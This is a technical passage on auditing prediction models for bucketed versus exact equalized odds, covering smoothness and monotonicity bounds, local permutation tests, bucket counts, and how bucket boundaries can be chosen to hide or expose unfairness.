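Suppose women's and men's salaries are both spread evenly within each $10,000 bucket. The model predicts each woman's salary exactly. For each man, it predicts the mirror image of his salary within the bucket, so it predicts $59,000 for a man who earns $51,000, and vice versa.

In the $50,000 to $60,000 bucket, the women's and men's predictions are both spread evenly across the bucket. The same is true in every other bucket, so the model satisfies bucketed equalized odds with zero tolerance. But it violates exact equalized odds at every salary except the bucket midpoints. For example, anyone who knows that a person earns $51,000 can tell the person's sex from the prediction.

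No real model would reverse men's salaries like this, but a less contrived model has the same effect. It predicts women's salaries exactly and gives each man a random number from the right bucket. The two distributions match again, although the predictions for men contain no information beyond their bucket. This could happen if the training data recorded women's salaries to the dollar and men's only in bands.

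Narrower buckets don't always limit the harm. They would in both versions, where the error for any man is at most $10,000. But a model could predict $0 for women in the lower half of each bucket and $1 million for those in the upper half, and do the opposite for men. Every bucket passes, however narrow, and at every salary the predictions for women and men are $1 million apart. To rule out such a model, the auditor has to assume something about how predictions change with salary.

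### What smoothness buys

A smoothness assumption lets us relate a bucketed result to exact equalized odds. Suppose that within each group, moving from salary y to salary y′ changes the distribution of predictions by at most L · |y − y′| in total variation distance, and that each bucket has width at most h. These assumptions give two bounds.

If exact equalized odds holds, any event about the prediction, such as "the prediction is above $60,000", has the same probability for women and men at each salary. By smoothness, this probability varies by at most Lh inside a bucket. The women's probability in the bucket is an average of these values, and so is the men's, with different weights. Both averages lie in the same range of length Lh, so they differ by at most Lh.

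Suppose bucketed equalized odds holds, so women and men have the same average probability over the bucket. At any salary in the bucket, each group's probability is within Lh of that average, so the two groups' probabilities differ by at most 2Lh.

If the bucketed condition holds only with a tolerance ε, in total variation distance, the second bound becomes ε + 2Lh. (Neykov and colleagues measure smoothness with a distance that is twice the total variation distance, so their constant is twice this L.)

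To get a sense of L, suppose a model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of σ. Then L is about 0.4/σ.

| Standard deviation of errors | Bucket width | Exact condition limits bucket gaps to | Bucketed condition limits gaps at each salary to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The bounds get worse as the model gets more accurate, because an accurate model's predictions closely follow salary. A perfect model never gives the same prediction to people who earn $51,000 and $51,001, so no finite L exists, which is why the perfect model could fail so badly.

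Part of the trouble is the choice of distance. Both arguments still work with the Wasserstein distance, which is measured in dollars. Suppose the distribution of predictions moves by at most M dollars for each dollar of salary. Exact equalized odds then implies bucket gaps of at most Mh dollars, and bucketed equalized odds implies gaps of at most 2Mh dollars at every salary. A perfect model has M = 1, and so does the mirror model within each bucket. Near the bucket edges, the mirror model's predictions for women and men are $10,000 apart, against a limit of $20,000. When salaries are spread evenly within the bucket, as they are here, the limit falls to $10,000, so the mirror model is as unfair as a passing model can be under this assumption.

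The first bound is often much too cautious, because it ignores how similar the groups' salaries are within the bucket. Let p be the share of women in the bucket. If the share of women at each salary varies by at most r across the bucket, then under exact equalized odds the gap is at most

(Lh · r) / (4p(1 − p)).

If the errors and the bucket width are both $10,000, there are equal numbers of women and men, and the share of women changes by five percentage points across the bucket, this gives a limit of 0.02 instead of 0.40. If both the predictions and the share of women change smoothly, r is itself proportional to h, so halving the bucket width cuts the limit to a quarter. Neykov and colleagues assume both kinds of smoothness when they study tests that sort the conditioning variable into bins.

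The share of women at a given salary corresponds to the *propensity score* in medical statistics, the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives a treatment. *The Central Role of the Propensity Score in Observational Studies* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 1981) proves a closely related result. If the subclasses come from an approximate score that is always within ε of the true one, then treatment is nearly independent of the patient's characteristics within each subclass, with a discrepancy below 2ε. A fair model can therefore pass an audit that uses wide buckets, as long as the share of women hardly changes across each bucket.

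### Reading a failure

Apart from chance, a bucket can fail because the model treats women and men with the same salary differently, or because the women and men in the bucket have different salaries.

A simple comparison can often separate them. The auditor runs the same audit with the true salaries in place of the predictions, which gives the gap that a perfect model would have in each bucket. Now assume that within a bucket, people with higher salaries are at least as likely to get a prediction above any given threshold. Under exact equalized odds, the model's gap in distribution functions then can't exceed the perfect model's gap. (The chance of a prediction of at most t falls as salary rises, so it is a weighted mixture of step functions of the form "salary is at most s", plus a constant. For each step function, the women's and men's averages differ by at most the salary gap.)

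If women's and men's salaries in a bucket differ by 0.05 on this scale and their predictions differ by 0.12, the difference in salaries can't account for the failure. After allowing for sampling error in both differences, the auditor can conclude that the model violates exact equalized odds somewhere in the bucket. This conclusion assumes that predictions tend to rise with salary, so it doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem.

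When the model's gap is smaller than the perfect model's, we can't tell from the failure whether the model violates exact equalized odds. Narrower buckets may help, if enough people remain in each. If the share of women changes smoothly with salary, halving the bucket width should cut a gap in average predictions to about a quarter when the gap comes only from salary differences within the bucket. A model that predicts $5,000 too little for women at every salary will still show a gap of about $5,000.

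### Reading a pass

A model may pass only because the sample was too small to reveal a gap, so the tolerance ε in the bound should be an upper confidence limit on the gap, not the observed gap. Suppose the auditor is confident that no bucket's gap exceeds 0.10 in total variation distance, and that the model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of $10,000. With $10,000 buckets, the gap at a particular salary could still be as large as 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90, so the pass shows very little about exact equalized odds. With $1,000 buckets the limit is 0.18, but few data sets have enough people for buckets that narrow.

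The auditor can also look for violations that buckets hide. Splitting each bucket in half exposes the mirror model, because women with salaries in the lower half get predictions in the lower half, while men with salaries in the lower half get predictions in the upper half. Comparing how closely predictions follow salaries within the bucket, separately for women and men, would expose the model that gives men random numbers. Neither check covers every violation.

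How much this matters depends on how the predictions are used. If a benefits office uses predicted income only to assign people to bands, and the buckets are those same bands, the mirror model does no harm because it puts every man in the correct band. But if a lender sets credit limits in proportion to predicted income, a man who earns $51,000 would get a limit about 16% higher than a woman with the same salary, even though the model passed in every bucket.

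## How many buckets the data can support, and where to cut

Narrower buckets make a bucketed result more informative about exact equalized odds, but they leave fewer people in each comparison. The smaller group is usually the first to have too few people to compare.

In the Communities and Crime data, Berk and colleagues count 227 communities in the smaller group and 1,767 in the other. With ten equal-sized buckets, the smaller group has about 23 communities per bucket if its communities are spread evenly across them. Suppose an auditor estimates the share of each group's communities in one bucket that have a predicted crime rate above some threshold, and the true share is one half in each group. For the smaller group, the estimate has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 22.7), or about 0.10. The other group has about 177 communities per bucket and a standard error of 0.04, so most of the uncertainty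 about the gap between the two shares comes from the smaller group. Doubling the larger group would reduce the standard error of the gap only from 0.111 to 0.108.

| Buckets | Smaller group, per bucket | Standard error of its share | 95% margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 227 | 0.03 | ±0.07 |
| 2 | 114 | 0.05 | ±0.10 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.07 | ±0.15 |
| 10 | 23 | 0.10 | ±0.22 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.15 | ±0.31 |

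To keep the standard error at or below s, the auditor can use at most 4s² × 227 buckets. That allows nine buckets for s = 0.10 but only two for s = 0.05.

These figures are for one threshold, but the bucketed condition covers every threshold, so the relevant gap is the largest one between the two groups' distribution functions, which is bigger. Even if a model satisfies the condition perfectly, chance alone typically produces a largest gap of nearly 0.2 in a bucket with 23 communities from one group and 177 from the other, and about 0.3 in the worst of the ten buckets. Ten buckets of this data therefore can't confirm that a model meets a tolerance of 0.1.

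Real groups rarely spread evenly across buckets. Suppose the 227 communities fall into the ten buckets as 80, 45, 30, 20, 15, 12, 10, 7, 5 and 3. The standard error is 0.06 in the fullest bucket and 0.29 in the emptiest, where the observed share can't equal one half because there are only three communities. The average squared standard error is 2.4 times what an even spread would give. Any uneven spread raises this average, because moving a community to a bucket of equal or larger size raises the squared standard error in the bucket it leaves by more than it lowers it in the bucket it joins.

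Auditors sometimes set a minimum count. Rathod, Chande and Nagda (2026), in *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning*, sorted 99,524 mortgage applications from the Chicago area into five clusters of financially similar applicants and compared approval rates within each cluster. They left out any group with fewer than 30 members in a cluster. Thirty is a low minimum, as their most extreme result shows. That result, an approval rate 0.25 times that of White applicants, comes from a group of 34 people in which lenders approved two. One more approval would have raised the ratio to 0.38.

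### Shuffling within buckets

An auditor who wants a yes-or-no answer with a controlled false alarm rate can use the local permutation test, with buckets in place of exact label values:

1. Sort people into buckets by their true label.
2. Compute a single number T for the gap between women's and men's predictions. For example, square the difference in average predictions in each bucket, weight it by the number of people there, and add up the results.
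3. Shuffle the sexes at random within each bucket, leaving labels and predictions in place, and compute T again.
4. Repeat step 3 B times.
5. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles where T is at least as large as the real T) / (B + 1). Reject if it is at most α.

With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so an auditor who wants to report p = 0.001 needs at least 999.

This test is exactly valid for bucketed equalized odds, because the proof that Angelopoulos and colleagues give for repeated label values also applies to buckets. Small buckets reduce the test's power, but its false alarm rate is no higher with three women in a bucket than with 23.

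The test is only approximately valid for exact equalized odds. If the women and men in a bucket have different salaries, even a fair model can produce a gap between their predictions. Shuffling removes this gap, so the real T tends to be larger than the shuffled ones.

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) bounds the extra false alarms that bucketing can cause. For a model that satisfies the exact condition, the rejection rate is at most α plus a total variation distance. This is the distance between samples of n people from the bucketed population and samples of the same size from an altered population, where prediction and attribute keep their separate distributions within each bucket but are independent there. The distance grows with n because it compares whole samples. If the distributions of prediction and attribute both change smoothly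 with the label, with a Lipschitz constant L in total variation distance, and no bucket is wider than h, the excess over α is at most a constant times √n · L · h. Quadrupling the sample while keeping the same buckets doubles this bound. The paper also constructs smooth populations that satisfy the exact condition but where a permutation test rejects almost every time, because the buckets shrink too slowly as the sample grows.

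Making the buckets very narrow can also reduce the test's power. In one simulation, two yes-or-no variables were always equal, which is the strongest dependence possible. The test's power still fell quickly as the number of values of the conditioning variable rose from 10 to 120 with the sample size fixed.

### The best number of buckets in theory

Neykov and colleagues worked out how small a violation any test could reliably detect. They rescaled the label to run from 0 to 1 and assumed that the distributions of the prediction and the attribute change by at most L times the change in the label. For models that violate equalized odds, they made the same assumption about the joint distribution of prediction and attribute. They measured the distance between distributions as twice the total variation distance.

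Their simplest test is for a prediction and an attribute that each take a few values, such as a high or low prediction and woman or man. It uses about n^(2/5) equal-width buckets. In each bucket with at least four people, it estimates the squared difference between how often each combination of prediction and attribute occurs and how often it would occur if the two were independent. It adds up these estimates, weighting each bucket by its number of people. The test detects any smooth violation whose distance from every distribution satisfying the exact condition is at least a constant times n^(−2/5). They also prove a matching lower bound, so no test can improve on this distance by more than a constant factor.

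A rough calculation explains the exponent. With K buckets of n/K people each, the estimate of the squared gap in each bucket has a random error of about K/n. Averaging over K buckets reduces the error to about √K/n. The auditor can detect a typical gap of ε if ε² is larger than √K/n, so using fewer buckets makes smaller gaps detectable. But under the smoothness assumption, a gap of size ε can reverse its sign over a label distance of about ε, and a wider bucket could average it away. The auditor therefore needs at least about 1/ε buckets. Setting K = 1/ε gives ε² = 1/(n√ε), so ε = n^(−2/5) and K = n^(2/5).

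Ignoring constants, this gives 21 buckets for the 1,994 communities in the crime data, 40 for 10,000 people and 100 for 100,000. Doubling the number of buckets, or halving the detectable distance, requires five to six times as many people. If the auditor sorts predictions into ten bands instead of two, the number of buckets falls by a factor of about 1.4 and the detectable distance rises by the same factor.

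Neykov and colleagues also prove a result for when all three variables are continuous, as in an audit for age. If the density of prediction and attribute is itself Lipschitz, the best number of buckets is about n^(2/7), or nine for the crime data. Neither this theorem nor the one for discrete variables covers the usual case for equalized odds, a two-valued attribute with real-valued predictions and labels. If the prediction is cut into as many bands as the label, extrapolating from the discrete formula suggests about n^(1/3) buckets, or 13 for the crime data.

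Whether a violation is detectable also depends on how many people it affects. A model that is unfair only to the top 2% of earners is at most 0.04 from a fair one on their scale, however badly it treats them. That is less than n^(−2/5) for the crime data, which is 0.048. The distance is also limited when one group is small. Suppose a model gives "high" predictions to half of all communities, but at every crime rate the two groups' rates of "high" predictions differ by g. If the smaller group is 11% of the data, the distance from a fair model is at most about 0.4g, so a distance of 0.048 corresponds to a gap of at least 0.12.

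These numbers show how K should grow with the sample size, but an auditor can't use them to choose a specific K because the constants are unknown and depend on L. The test also depends on an unspecified constant, ζ. It rejects when its statistic exceeds ζn^(1/5), and ζ must be large enough for the population's smoothness.

Kim and colleagues replace this threshold with one computed by shuffling and prove that the test still detects violations at the same rate, but their guarantee against false alarms covers fewer populations. To cover more of them, they use two sizes of bucket. The auditor might compute the gap in $10,000 buckets but shuffle sexes only among people in the same $2,500 sub-bucket. This keeps the shuffled people comparable while leaving enough people in each wide bucket to measure a gap. Under some further conditions, it increases the smallest distance the test can detect by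 at most a constant factor.

### Buckets of two

*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, July 2026) took narrow shuffling much further. Its buckets adapt to the data. The auditor groups people with similar labels, without looking at their predictions or attributes. A simple way is to sort everyone by salary and take m people at a time. With m = 2, the lowest earner pairs with the second lowest, the third with the fourth, and so on.

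The auditor can use any statistic that doesn't depend on the order of people within a bucket. For example, a salary audit for bias against women can score each pair of people. A pair with one woman and one man scores +1 if the man has the higher prediction and −1 if the woman does. Pairs of the same sex score 0. If the model is fair and the two salaries in a mixed pair are nearly equal, +1 and −1 are about equally likely. The auditor adds up the scores and compares the total with the totals that random swaps within the pairs produce.

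For a model that satisfies exact equalized odds, Chen and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is at most α + δ, where

δ = 4 · Σ (m_k − 1) · D_k · E_k.

The sum runs over the buckets, and m_k is the number of people in bucket k. D_k is the largest total variation distance between the prediction distributions at any two labels in the bucket, and E_k is the same quantity for the attribute. For sex, E_k is the largest difference in the share of women between any two labels in the bucket. Because the bound multiplies D_k and E_k, a bucket adds little to it if either one is very small.

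Suppose 2,000 salaries lie $50 apart, the model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of $10,000, and the share of women changes by five percentage points per $10,000. Within a pair, D is 0.002 and E is 0.00025, so δ = 4 × 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.00025 = 0.002. A test at level 0.05 then has a false alarm rate of at most 0.052. With ten buckets of 200 people, the same formula gives about 151, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. The true rate might still be acceptable, but we can't show that with this theorem.

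If the statistic is a sum of one score per bucket, a stronger bound often applies:

false alarm rate ≤ α + 2√(ε · δ),

where ε compares the largest range of any bucket's score with the typical random variation in the total. It usually shrinks like 1/√K. For smooth distributions on a fixed label range, the general bound guarantees validity in large samples if K grows faster than n^(1/2). The stronger bound needs K to grow only faster than n^(2/5), just above the number Neykov and colleagues use.

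The impossibility theorem still applies here. Chen and colleagues prove that, for essentially any population, the average of D × E over neighbouring pairs goes to zero as the sample grows, but the convergence can be arbitrarily slow. The auditor therefore still has to assume that neighbours are similar enough at the sample size available.

Buckets can be as small as two people without losing much power. Chen and colleagues compare the test with an ideal one that knows the true distributions, in a model with normally distributed noise and weak dependence of the same strength at every label. With m people per bucket, the signal-to-noise ratio is √((m − 1)/m) times the ideal, or 0.71 for pairs and 0.91 for buckets of six. Since the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the sample size, matching the ideal test's power takes about twice as many people with pairs, 20% more with buckets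 of six, and 11% more with buckets of ten. For a given K, equal-sized buckets give the most power.

A direct calculation gives the same factor of 0.71 for a two-valued attribute and a constant difference in average predictions. In data the size of the crime data, about 200 of the 997 pairs would contain one community from each group if the groups mix evenly along the label. The share of these pairs in which the community from the smaller group has the higher prediction would have a standard error of 0.035, compared with 0.10 for one of the ten buckets. The test can't show where along the label's range a violation occurs, because it pools all the pairs. An auditor needs a few large buckets to report a gap for each salary band, but many tiny ones are better for testing the exact condition.

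Pooling also lets opposite violations cancel. Chen and colleagues suggest averaging the absolute values of the buckets' covariances, which prevents this in larger buckets. This method can't work with pairs, because swapping two people only reverses the sign of their covariance, so every shuffle would give the same total and the p-value would always be 1. To avoid this problem, the auditor can use two bucket sizes, as Kim and colleagues do, by adding up the pairs' signed scores in each $10,000 band and taking the absolute value of each band's total, while still swapping only within pairs. The general bound covers this statistic too.

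Chen and colleagues ran three simulations, each with 1,000 trials per setting:

- **Spacing.** They paired neighbours in samples of 50 to 6,400 and stretched the label's range as the sample grew. Both variables were fair by construction. False alarms stayed under control when the range grew like n^0.5 or n^0.6, but not when it grew like n^0.75. The general bound guarantees control only for ranges that grow more slowly than n^0.5, so the test did better than that bound requires.
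- **Bucket size.** The label affected both variables through a cubic curve, in samples of 200 to 6,400. Larger buckets produced more false alarms, and the largest had a rate close to 1 in small samples. When there was real but weak dependence, equal-sized buckets had more power than equal-width ones, and buckets of six came close to the ideal test.
- **Two dimensions.** The conditioning variable was a position on a ring, which a square grid divides badly. Buckets that an algorithm fitted to the data had more power than a grid with the same average count. Going from four to eight points per bucket helped much more than going from eight to twelve.

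The second simulation gives a reason to be cautious about the minimax optimum of about n^(2/5) buckets, which puts about n^(3/5) people in each. Chen and colleagues note that buckets of this size can need a very large sample before their false alarm rate settles, even with fairly well-behaved data.

### Monotonicity instead of smoothness

In *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity*, Hore, Soloff and colleagues (2026) assume that one variable tends to rise with the conditioning variable, instead of assuming smoothness. For equalized odds with income as the label, this means that a higher earner is at least as likely as a lower earner to get a prediction above any given threshold.

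To test for bias against women, the auditor pairs women with men who earn the same or slightly less, using labels and attributes but not predictions. If the model is fair, monotonicity means that the woman's prediction should be higher at least half the time. The test counts the pairs where the man's prediction is higher and compares this count with what random swaps within pairs would produce. If the man's prediction is higher in 22 of 30 pairs, the auditor rejects fairness at the 5% level, because 30 fair coin flips give at least 22 heads with probability 0.008.

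Hore and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is at most α at every sample size, no matter how far apart the salaries in a pair are. The auditor can also weight pairs differently or use the size of the difference in predictions. A poor choice of pairs only reduces power. For example, if a model predicts $5,000 too little for women and each woman earns $4,000 more than the man she is paired with, her prediction will be only about $1,000 lower than his, and the test will probably miss the bias. To test for bias against men, the auditor needs to use a second set of pairs, in which the man earns more, and correct for running two tests.

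This assumption holds for any model whose prediction is the true salary plus an error that doesn't depend on salary. It also holds when errors are proportional to salary, provided that no prediction is negative. A model whose predictions stop rising above $200,000 still satisfies it, because the assumption allows predictions to stay level.

A rise in the *average* prediction isn't enough. Suppose predictions are normally distributed around the true salary, with a standard deviation of $5,000 for people earning $50,000 and $20,000 for people earning $60,000. The average prediction rises with salary, but the chance of a prediction below $40,000 also rises, from about 2% to 16%. Predictions can also fall as salary rises because the mix of people changes. In the earlier example, nurses earn $61,350 and site managers earn $61,400. If the model predicts $70,000 for nurses and $55,000 for site managers,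 monotonicity fails, and pairing male nurses with female site managers could make a fair model look biased against women.

An auditor can look for such problems by plotting the share of predictions above several thresholds against salary. The plot can show a broad decline but not a reversal between two nearby salaries, so the auditor must also justify the assumption using knowledge of the model and the labor market. The assumption is more plausible for an accurate salary model than for one that relies heavily on a few job titles. The auditor can instead make the assumption about the attribute, for example that the share of women never rises with salary. Hore and colleagues tried the test on diabetes risk factors, controlling for age, but not on a fairness audit.

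### Equal width or equal numbers

Quantile buckets give more statistical power, but power depends on how the smaller group is spread across the buckets as well as on total counts. When the label is skewed, the top quantile bucket also groups very different people together. In the Chicago mortgage data, the average incomes in the four income quartiles were $53,000, $87,000, $129,000 and $278,000, even after Rathod and colleagues clipped incomes at $1,025,000. One applicant in the top quartile could earn several times as much as another.

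Equal-width buckets span the same number of dollars, but the top ones are nearly empty. For salaries, a reasonable compromise is for each bucket to cover the same *percentage* range, such as $50,000 to $60,000 and $100,000 to $120,000. Errors in salary predictions often grow with salary, so a difference of $10,000 matters less at the top. The auditor can merge neighbouring buckets that contain too few people from either group, and should report which ones were merged. If the top bucket contains no women, merging it hides that the data can't support a comparison there, so it is more honest to leave the bucket out and report that the audit doesn't cover those salaries.

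Tied labels can make it impossible to form quantile buckets of equal size. *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation* (Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues, 2026) notes that a boundary is a threshold on the value, so everyone with the same value must go in the same bucket. If 15% of people earn exactly the minimum wage, no set of ten salary buckets can hold 10% each. Software may then return fewer buckets than the auditor requested, or buckets of unequal size.

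Ties are less of a problem for testing. Chen and colleagues' buckets are lists of people rather than salary ranges, so an auditor may split people with the same salary between two buckets, as long as the split ignores predictions and attributes. People with identical labels are also ideal to shuffle, because D and E are zero within their bucket. In the rounded crime data, most neighbouring pairs would have exactly the same rate.

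### Choosing cuts that pass

Someone who wants a model to pass can choose bucket boundaries that hide a violation. Suppose salaries are evenly distributed between $50,000 and $70,000 for both sexes, and a model predicts every man's salary exactly. It predicts $5,000 too little for women below $60,000 and $5,000 too much for women above it. With a cut at $60,000, the largest gap between the distribution functions of men's and women's predictions is 0.5 in both buckets. Without the cut, the average predictions for women and men are equal and the gap falls to 0.25, so the model would pass at a tolerance of 0.3.

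Trying several sets of boundaries also makes it more likely that at least one will give the desired result by chance. If a test detects a real violation 70% of the time, a model with that violation would pass at least one of five independent tests with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Different cuts of the same data aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but still above the 30% chance of passing a single test. Similarly, with five independent tests at the 5% level, a fair model would fail at least one 23% of the time.

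Asudeh and colleagues show how much the choice of boundaries can affect the mix of groups in each bucket. They consider data publishers who replace exact incomes with bands before sharing a file. In their example, 16 people sorted by income belong to two groups of eight. Four equal buckets put three members of one group and one of the other in the lowest bucket. Moving the cuts so that the buckets hold six, two, four and four people splits every bucket evenly between the groups. Their algorithm looks for the most even bucket sizes that keep each group's share the same in every bucket, or within a chosen tolerance.

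Choosing cuts that give every salary bucket the same share of women may help get enough women into each one, but it changes what bucketed equalized odds means. The bucketed condition then implies statistical parity, as it did with within-group quantiles, so a perfect model must fail in at least one bucket whenever women's and men's salaries have different distributions. An auditor could use such cuts to fail an accurate model while appearing to make the comparison fairer.

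Balanced cuts may not exist. A boundary can balance women and men only if the same share of each group earns less than it. If men earn more than women at every percentile, no boundary meets this condition. Rathod and colleagues had this problem with 103,481 mortgage applications and seven racial categories. With five equal-sized income buckets, a group's share of a bucket differed from its share of all applicants by up to 9.6 percentage points. They found no cuts that kept the difference within three, four or five points. They did find cuts that kept it within eight points, but the bucket sizes then differed from equal by 29% on average.

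The simplest protection is to fix the boundaries before anyone has the model's predictions, and to publish them with the reason for each. They could come from tax bands, the previous year's salaries or a public pay survey. For the permutation test, they can also be chosen from the labels in the audit sample, because Chen and colleagues' proof allows buckets to depend on labels. The proof doesn't cover buckets that also depend on who is a woman, so an auditor who wants to guarantee a minimum number of women per bucket should use a separate sample to choose the boundaries.

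An auditor can also report several values of K if the list is fixed in advance. Five, ten and 20 buckets work well together if each set of cuts subdivides the one before. To get a single p-value, the auditor can shuffle sexes only within the 20 narrowest buckets, compute a standardized gap for each K after every shuffle, and keep the largest of the three. The p-value is the share of shuffles, counting the real data as one of them, where this maximum is at least as large as in the real data. The test has an exact level for the condition with 20 buckets, needs no correction for trying three grids, and can detect a broad violation that is too faint to see in any one narrow bucket. For every bucket at each K, the report should give the gap, its margin of error and the number of women and men, so that readers can see whether a bucket has a small gap or too few people to measure one.
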